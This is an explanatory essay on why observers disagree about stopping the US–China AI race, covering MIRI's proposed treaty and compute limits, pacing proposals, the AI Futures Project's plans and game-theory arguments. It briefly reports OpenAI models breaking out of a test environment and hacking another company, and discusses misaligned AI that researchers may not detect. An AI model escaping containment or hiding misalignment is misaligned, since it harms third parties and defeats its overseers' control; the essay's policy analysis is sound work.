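# Why observers disagree about whether the AI race can be stopped

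## What the AI race is and what stopping it would mean

The AI race is the competition, between companies and between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) first. American firms lead it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, lists the four biggest developers as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Meta, the owner of Facebook, also competes. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, are close behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

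The American and Chinese governments are both involved in the race. The US strategy is to reduce regulation and expand AI infrastructure and chip manufacturing, according to the *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The US also uses export controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, regards the leading Chinese projects as tied to the ruling party. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that these projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than the lead they hold.

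Money drives the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few unregulated firms in an outright race for market share and investors' cash. But people who fear the technology also race, because they fear somebody else's version of it more. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the labs' situation to a game in which both players would do better if both held back, yet each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so neither holds back. Anthropic, for example, does better by carrying on whether or not OpenAI slows. A rule that binds both companies would remove the dilemma, which is why so much of the argument about stopping concerns governments. Countries face the same dilemma, but there is no government above them to impose such a rule.

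### What the racers are trying to build

Competitors in the AI race are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Definitions vary slightly. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for a halt, require a system "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Politicians have begun to use the word more loosely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". So the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the headline of Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is not necessarily about superintelligence in the strict sense.

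A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The frontier has moved fast. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line of code, whereas they now write most of the code at major AI companies. This matters for AI development because AI is itself built out of code. Automated AI research means AI systems doing most of the work of building better AI systems. Amodei believes that a weaker form of it has been speeding up the whole field since the summer of 2026. If AI systems took over the rest of the work, human researchers would no longer limit the pace of progress, and a lead of a few months might widen instead of closing. To a company or government that expects this, second place looks much worse than it does in an ordinary technology market.

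The debate over stopping the AI race moved quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 12 September, the leaders of the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace. Two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law to pace frontier AI development and announced that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily.

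### What a government could limit

Outlawing an idea does not make it disappear, so proposals for stopping the race target what developers need to make progress. The most important inputs are computing power, methods and people.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, which gradually adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers count the calculations in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute appeals to would-be regulators because it is physical. The chips are expensive, frontier development takes thousands of them, and their supply chain is concentrated, so Scher and colleagues think governments could locate existing chips and track new ones. Their proposal would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a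 severe limit given that, by their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much.

Algorithms, the methods by which developers turn compute into capability, are much harder to control. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take about a ninth as much in two years, and a developer could build it while staying well below a compute limit that once ruled it out. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research as well as chips, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

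Such a restriction would apply to people. By their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to interview and for whistleblowers to matter. The three inputs also depend on one another. If a government controlled only chips, researchers could find ways around the shortage, while controls on researchers alone would not stop chips from becoming cheaper and more plentiful.

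Developers cannot recall some of the AI models they have already released. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Training such a model takes a large cluster of chips, but copying it takes only storage, and copies sit on machines all over the world. A government could prevent developers from training new models, but it could not realistically collect every copy of the existing ones, so the public would still have them even under a strict halt.

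### Four outcomes that people call "stopping"

People have argued about stopping the AI race for years without settling what stopping would mean. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, reports that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant. One of them, David Manheim, came away thinking that many opponents had attacked something the supporters were not proposing. "Stopping" can refer to at least four different outcomes, and evidence against one may not count against another.

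A full halt would end work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable, in every country able to do that work. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, people would keep using existing models and developers would keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but the ban on large training runs and frontier research might last for decades. They insist on including every country because they expect that, without global enforcement, even a pact between the United States and China would hold back AI only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

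A halt in one country would be much more limited than a worldwide one. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. It would pause development of the most advanced systems in the United States until a new federal department had written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Such a law could fully achieve its aims in the United States while the race continued abroad. Whether that would be a failure depends on what its supporters wanted. A six-month pause to write rules might be worthwhile even if China used the time to catch up, and it might also make a later agreement with China easier or harder to reach.

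Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains without ending them. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take longer over each step and let outsiders check their safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* collects views on how slow that would be from people who supported the employees' letter. Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto a car already doing 65 miles an hour. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", which means the frontier could be paced while AI improved faster than it ever has. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks for the tools to pace but does not ask anyone to use them yet.

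A ban on superintelligence alone would let developers keep improving their models up to some limit. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call for such a ban, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely, and strong public support. The Sanders–Casar bill contains a permanent version alongside its temporary pause. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, so a system could fall under the ban without being better than people at everything. The limit is hard to set in advance. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous abilities, so they set their own limit low. A government that took the ban seriously and shared their uncertainty would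 have to forbid much of the work on weaker systems too, and the ban would begin to resemble a halt.

### Could, will and should

Even when observers agree on what outcome would count as stopping the race, they may disagree about what "can" means. Suppose two analysts are discussing a worldwide halt. They agree that inspectors could find and count the world's AI chips, that a treaty would need both Washington and Beijing, that neither government wants one today, and that there is a one-in-five chance of a shock large enough to change both governments' minds in time. One analyst says the race can be stopped because all that is missing is a decision governments are free to make, while the other says it can't because that decision is missing. They would make the same predictions about every future event, but the first treats what governments want as something that could change, and the second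 treats it as fixed, along with the facts about chips.

Whether the AI race could be stopped, whether it will be, and whether it should be are separate questions. It could be stopped if some course of action open to governments and companies would end it. It will be stopped if they take that course. It should be stopped if the world would be better for it, costs included. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their proposed agreement would be "technically sufficient" if governments adopted it then, that the political will did not exist, and that governments ought to act anyway. By contrast, Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that a pause might last far longer than its supporters intended, as supposedly temporary moratoria on other technologies had, and he counted this as a strong reason against most kinds of pause.

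Observers often combine the questions of whether the race can be stopped and whether it should be. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons in the same sentence: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. The benefits and the prospect of safety bear only on whether the race should stop. The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a halt that China does not join, but a much weaker one to a halt that also binds China. Amodei comes closer to addressing feasibility in his September essay, where he raises the difficulty of verifying that authoritarian governments comply.

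Forecasts can also affect what they predict. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would go on without him. If every developer reasons that way, the belief that nobody will stop becomes partly self-fulfilling. Karpf's remark that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" is best read as a claim about what could happen, not about how likely it is.

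### The beliefs on which people part

A belief is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion. For example, a woman plans to take the train to the airport because she thinks the motorway is jammed. If she would drive on learning that the road was clear, her belief about the jam is a crux. She may also dislike paying for parking, but if she would still take the train when parking was cheaper, the price of parking is not a crux. Many of the points people raise in arguments over AI are not cruxes either.

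In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denied that AI developers were in a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that the situation had become so dangerous that a company should stop even if its rivals carried on, and that its stopping would make it easier for them to follow. He added that this conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, did not yet agree but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. His view also depends on the level of danger, and the news had changed both men's assessments of it. Mowshowitz thinks sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. Manheim similarly concluded in 2023 that most of the differences among the debaters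 were about predictions and few were about values.

Views on whether the AI race can be stopped depend mostly on a few other beliefs, starting with how soon very powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Someone who expects decades of gentle progress has little reason to support a halt, while someone who expects a crisis next year may doubt that any treaty could be ready in time. Observers also differ on whether the American and Chinese governments would agree to stop. Washington would have to restrain companies it has so far encouraged, and Beijing would have to accept limits while it was behind, or believed it was. Even if both were willing, each would want proof that the other was keeping its promise, so much depends on whether inspectors could detect a secret project and whether governments could shut down one they found. Finally, a halt based on counting chips would work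 only if dangerous systems still required many of them, and some people expect better algorithms to let developers build such systems with too little hardware for anyone to notice.

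## The case that the race can be stopped

People who think governments could stop the race point out that frontier developers need thousands of specialised chips, that only a handful of companies can make them, and that most of the developers answer to one of two governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They write in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, that states could probably find and monitor every relevant facility with little effect on ordinary people's computers.

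The most detailed plan for doing this is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. Their argument assumes less than the book's. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments already impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

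### The treaty MIRI proposes

The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first, and perhaps the only, members of an Executive Council that acts only when all its members agree. A technical body would track chips, review training runs and update the limits day to day. In an emergency its director could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Since decisions must be unanimous, however, either government could block a change that the other thought urgent.

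The limits on training depend on how much compute a developer uses:

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
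| Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The last rule deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and had released the weights of many. Governments could not stop people from running the released models, but they could stop anyone with a large cluster of chips from improving them much. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into it. But they chose compute because inspectors can measure it, whereas nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

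To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. According to Scher and colleagues, a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Somebody who stayed just under the limit could therefore train a small model in secret, but would need years to train a forbidden one. A hidden cluster ten times larger would need only about ten weeks, which helps explain why they set the limit so low.

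Companies would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

New chips should be easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest features on these chips. Monitors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan complicates this because its factories are indispensable and its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear materials under which Taiwan accepts international inspections although it is not a party to the nuclear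 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty would also ban research on ways to make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on methods for spreading training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Such restrictions have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person works for a private company. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre gave its weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

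Other parts of the plan have precedents too. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START I treaty, which took effect in 1994, led to hundreds of inspections in the United States and the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues claim only that such examples show governments can adopt similar measures, not that the measures would work for AI. Most of the examples also concern weapons that governments already had and understood. As a precedent for banning a technology in advance, Scher and colleagues cite the international protocol against blinding laser weapons, which they note does not try to prevent anyone from developing or testing one.

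### What could weaken it

Scher and colleagues considered their agreement technically sufficient in late 2025 but warned that later advances could weaken it. Better algorithms would make each permitted training run more productive. Governments might also build large secret data centres, though the researchers thought that these probably did not exist yet.

A third danger is that existing models become capable enough to do AI research themselves. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running the available models did not seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer. Once running models could do that, inspectors would have to check how people were using finished models as well as whether they were training new ones, and Scher and colleagues say this might become very expensive or even impossible. If Amodei is right that AI has been speeding up the whole field since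 the summer of 2026, adopting the 2025 draft unchanged would give governments less protection today than it would have a year ago.

The authors also admit that the political will is missing. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, so their case depends on leaders changing their minds, which improving the treaty cannot bring about. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal responds that governments often gain the will to act quite suddenly. A frightening near miss or a surge of public support could create it.

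In the meantime, governments could work towards the treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and start tracking the chips in their own countries. Next, they would open channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after that. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but it does not limit anyone's training.

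### Pausing before there is a deal

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, responded to Amodei's latest essay on 1 December 2026 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026). The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for the stages, to gain time and show China that the US is serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under the group's fallback, Plan B, if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the US looked for ways to slow China down.

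Lifland does not think an American slowdown alone would be enough. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The short lead also makes pausing first look risky, since Chinese companies could use the months of negotiation to catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, said in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the US should still regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow down too. If so, a pause would shorten the US lead by much less than the length of the pause. But if Chinese developers can advance the frontier on their own, negotiators would have very little time.

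Plan A, the deal the group hopes to reach, appears in a long scenario published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They declare their data centres and temporarily stop all new training, while people go on using existing models. After long negotiations, developers start training again at a slower pace and under strict transparency rules. Companies must publish how they train their models and let outsiders see their research, which makes dangerous practices easier to spot and lets other companies and countries catch up. In the mid-2030s the world pauses again, this time with AI that matches top human experts but works faster and more cheaply. Researchers use the pause to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems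 reliably pursue what people want. If they do not solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Plan A could leave the world with a faster race than before if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if this happened after several years, the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and would go correspondingly faster. He therefore wants the data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if it ends. To arrange this, the scenario in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* puts new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia. Each country could quickly seize the other's machines, so the owner would destroy them first.

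Plan A begins with a halt but is mostly a way of slowing down. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers do not think people can hold off superintelligence altogether. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". They call a fuller and longer halt Plan S, and Lifland links to MIRI's treaty as an example. Lifland would accept either plan as the result of negotiations. But the group fears that even a well-run Plan S could collapse within about a decade. They would rather use a limited period of cooperation to build more capable AI under supervision, partly so that it can help with alignment.

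Scher and colleagues doubt that this help would be safe to rely on, because an AI able to solve the hardest alignment problems might itself be misaligned, and researchers could find it difficult to tell. They also admit that their proposed agreement may not last long enough. The choice between the plans thus depends on whether one worries more about the treaty breaking down or about the AI that developers would build while it held.

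Neither group predicts success. Plan A gives a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo thinks the race could be stopped but probably won't be, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan does happen.

### How many people would have to agree

Supporters of a halt sometimes point out that very few people would have to agree to it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Musk and Amodei lead the four biggest American developers. If they decided to stop and Xi Jinping held Chinese companies to the same terms, most frontier work would end. All five men are rich or powerful, and good at getting difficult things done. Several of the developers' leaders have also described the race as extremely dangerous. Scher and colleagues quote Altman, who in 2015 called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence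 of humanity", and Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10–25%.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only a few hundred of them are critical to progress.

But the people who run AI companies may not have the power to stop them. Most chief executives depend on boards and investors who expect growth and could replace a leader who gave it up. Musk has more control over his company than the others, but he too needs investors' money. If an American president signed an agreement, Congress could refuse to support it or a successor could abandon it. So a small group might be able to start a halt, but many more people would have to tolerate it for years. A law that bound every company would help with part of this problem, since no executive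 would have to explain to shareholders why a rival was ahead.

### The comparison with the Second World War

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that states could make such large sacrifices alongside a rival, since enemies have joined forces against greater threats before. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Britain and the United States allied with the Soviet Union against Germany. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP. MIRI expects a halt to cost far less, though it would mean giving up many of the benefits of faster AI development for a time.

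Kokotajlo uses the same war to describe how a deal would work from day to day. He told Rodriguez and Cox that he pictures hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, as American and Soviet staffs were when they planned the war, rather than two governments signing a treaty and going home. He notes that those staffs managed this without much trust, while the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb.

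The comparison is good evidence that a halt would be affordable, but weaker evidence that governments would agree to one. The Soviet Union became Britain's ally after Germany invaded Soviet territory, when Stalin needed no persuading that the danger was real. MIRI acknowledges that some people will find the threat from superintelligence less clear, but expects it to become clearer with time. The list also leaves out rivals who failed to unite against a common danger, and the longest alliance on it lasted ten years, whereas a halt might have to last for decades. Wartime cooperation survived the spying, but a halt might not survive the discovery that one partner was secretly working on the forbidden technology.

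### Countries that stay out

Even if Washington and Beijing kept their promises, another country could continue the race, a problem MIRI describes in some detail. Researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, and members might secretly send work there. Companies in countries considering joining would lobby against it, for fear that competitors elsewhere would undercut them. If enough governments expected this, they might never join.

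MIRI replies that a coalition could make staying out unattractive and unproductive. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer countries would get help with the costs of monitoring. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would also refuse to import outsiders' AI services. Citizens of member countries could not fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere in the world, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

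If a country pressed on anyway, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. The draft treaty allows limited military strikes on the facilities as a last resort, provided the attackers explain themselves publicly, try to spare bystanders and stop once the project stops.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, because its own leaders would die too. They suspect that people who worry about countries defying a ban are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Some governments might well take that bet. Yudkowsky and Soares think the true odds are far worse, and that leaders could come to see this. Other governments would have to deter any government that still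 believed the better odds, and they would need to be frightened enough to carry out their threats.

The record of nuclear weapons is not reassuring enough to support the reply. MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that pursue dangerous technology, but North Korea got the bomb despite sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also have nuclear weapons. Many people still count that treaty as a success, because only a few countries have built the bomb since. A ban on superintelligence would have to work without a single such failure, as Scher and colleagues themselves stress.

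Nobody outside the existing supply chain can readily make the best chips, which should make AI easier to control. This helps only while dangerous AI still requires large numbers of these chips. MIRI accepts that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but it thinks a country short of chips would need many years of research to develop them.

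The reply is weakest for China. MIRI argues that if China joined the United States and its allies, it would be virtually impossible for any outsider to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. But if China stayed out, the coalition would be trying to restrain a country with some of the world's best AI developers, a growing chip industry and nuclear weapons. Under the AI Futures Project's plan for that situation, Plan B, the race continues.

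## The case that the race cannot be stopped

Many people who think nobody can stop the race expect China to stay out of any agreement. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that if one company did not use it, others would do so nearly as fast. He also argued that AI promises so much money and military power that people find it very hard to restrain.

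Other writers have built a separate argument on each of these reasons, and answering one argument does not answer the others. A treaty that China kept would address the worry about authoritarian countries, but it would not stop somebody else from using a simple formula.

### If one side stops, the other wins

David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, argues that slowing down would let China win the race. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that beat leading American ones in blind tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks responded that America was hampering itself with bans on new data centres and plans for federal agencies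 to approve models before release. "The rest of the world won't play by our rules," he wrote. In his view, America won the internet by letting companies build without asking permission, and could win AI the same way. If only American developers have to wait for approval, and their Chinese rivals are close behind, the Americans could lose their lead.

When the leaders of the biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace in September, Sacks made the same point about adversaries catching up. But he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down anyway. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes his reply that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He objected to two things the companies wanted from the government: an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval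 process that would override product liability.

The dare makes more sense as a test of sincerity than as a proposal, because a voluntary slowdown would also let Chinese companies catch up, which is what Sacks warns about. According to Berkowitz, Sacks wrote that if the companies did not slow down, their appeal would turn out to be a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors. His case therefore combines two separate claims, one about China and one about American regulators. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. Someone could agree with Marcus on that and still expect China to continue if America stopped.

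Trump said of the rivalry that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Beijing also dismissed the executives' calls for a slowdown, describing them as fear-mongering, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*.

Amodei disagrees with Sacks about regulation and takes the dangers of AI much more seriously, yet in January he reached a similar conclusion about stopping. He could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value and "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism". He thought that at most a "slight moderation" was possible, in which democracies would slow their rivals for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, then use some of the time gained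 to build AI more carefully. He has since called for frontier development to be paced more deliberately, but he still rejects a halt.

Supporters of a halt still complain, as Manheim did in 2023, that their opponents argue against a proposal nobody has made. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* parodies the exchange. A supporter keeps proposing an agreement that would bind both America and China, and an opponent keeps replying that China would destroy America if America paused alone. The complaint is fair to Sacks, who warns about rules that bind only Americans, but less fair to Amodei, who doubts that a mutual agreement is achievable.

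In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad Amir, who studies international security at Deakin University, considers a mutual slowdown limited to the most capable systems. It would be triggered by agreed levels of risk and verified among the few developers able to build such systems. He asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was keeping it, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. Each government would have to give up an advantage today although its rival might already be cheating. Amir thinks limits that benefit a country whatever its rivals do have a better chance, such as requiring human approval before weapons kill anyone, which protects a military from its own machines.

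Others worry that a campaign for a mutual pause would produce a unilateral one, because politicians would find it easier to restrain companies at home than to negotiate abroad. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to one version of this argument, treats it as one of the most important objections. But it argues that a movement strong enough to win over sixty senators would probably also win over the president, who could then open talks with other countries.

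The rivalry argument needs at least three things to be true. First, China must be unwilling to stop on any terms that the United States could offer and verify. The evidence for this is mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November article in the Communist Party's theory journal that warned of a threat to human survival but did not call for slowing down. Second, Chinese companies must be able to advance the frontier without American progress to follow, which Kokotajlo doubts. Third, leaders must expect the winner to be better off. Yudkowsky and Soares hope leaders will come to believe that superintelligence would kill its builders too, in which case they would see no benefit in winning.

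Rivalry with China also explains only part of the race. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that American AI leaders say China gives them no choice but to race, although the strongest pressure on them seems to come from each other. An American law could remove that pressure without China's help.

### Somebody will build it eventually

Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop and kept their word, somebody else might still build superintelligence, because the method is not much of a secret. Amodei thinks powerful AI almost emerges "spontaneously from the right combination of data and raw computation", and that it probably became inevitable when people invented the transistor. Amir argues that nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread. He points out that within a year after the United States restricted exports of advanced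 chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips of a kind the controls were meant to block.

A simple recipe for AI can still require scarce inputs. Raw computation is half of Amodei's formula, and MIRI's treaty would control that half. Amodei himself wrote in January that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". If he is right, knowing the recipe is not enough to stay in the race, and the argument that the race cannot be stopped needs a further reason to think that controls will fail.

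*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes an argument from game theory. Agreements between rivals often last because each side expects to deal with the other again, so a country that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. The folk theorem shows that players who care enough about the future can keep cooperating for this reason. The essay argues that this incentive fails with AI because, above some level of capability, one developer's AI would improve so quickly that its rivals could never catch up and would give in. The first developer to reach that level would therefore not have to fear punishment for breaking an agreement.

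The essay supports this with a calculation. Call the crossing of that level a breakout, and let p<sub>t</sub> be the chance that somebody achieves one in year t if nobody has done so already. The chance of getting through n years without a breakout is:

(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

As n grows without limit, this product stays above zero only if the yearly chances add up to a finite total. If the chance starts at 2% and halves every year, the total is 4%, and the chance of never having a breakout is about 96%. If it stays at 2%, the total grows without limit, and the chance of never having a breakout is zero. Even a yearly chance that shrinks towards zero may not shrink fast enough. If it were one in two in the first year, one in three in the second, one in four in the third and so on, the chance of lasting n years without a breakout would be one in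 n + 1, which also falls towards zero.

The author expects the yearly chance to hold steady or rise as the world's compute grows, more developers join in and AI improves. If so, a breakout is certain sooner or later. But "later" could be a long way off, as the chance of a halt lasting for various periods shows:

| Yearly chance of a breakout | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
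| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 0 |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 1% at first, rising by one percentage point a year | 57% | 10% | Almost 0 | 0 |

The calculation rules out a permanent halt in every row, but it rules out a halt of ten or twenty years only if the yearly chance of a breakout is high, and the essay doesn't estimate that chance. A ten-year delay like the one in Plan A would probably survive a yearly chance of 2%. MIRI's treaty is more likely to fail because it might have to last for decades. Even a halt that eventually fails could be worth having, since at 5% a year the average wait for a breakout would be twenty years. The same reasoning makes nuclear war certain if the yearly risk never falls, but that is hardly a reason to stop trying to reduce it.

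The yearly chance also depends on what governments do. The author expects it to stay high partly because compute is growing, but a halt would stop much of that growth. It might also fall if researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely, because governments could then end the halt on purpose. But the author worries that a pause would favour the most reckless developers, because those willing to break the rules would also be the least likely to take care. A breakout after fifteen years of cheating might therefore be more dangerous than one in an open race.

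The essay also makes a much stronger claim, that no rational government would pause at all, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. The infinite product cannot establish this, because the folk theorem still works in games that are certain to end one day, provided the chance of ending in any given round is small. The author accepts that the theorem can accommodate accidental endings, but argues that AI is different because a player ends the game by choosing to win it. The size of the prize and the chance of getting away with cheating therefore both matter.

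The argument is that governments cannot estimate that chance, because a secret project could look just like ordinary research until it succeeded. They should therefore choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what a government gets and what it could have got by choosing differently. Suppose winning is worth 100, being beaten 0, an honest pause 1 and being caught cheating −10. A government that pauses while its rival wins gets 0 when it could have got 100, a regret of 100. A government that cheats and is caught gets −10 when it could have got 1, a regret of only 11, so on these figures it should cheat.

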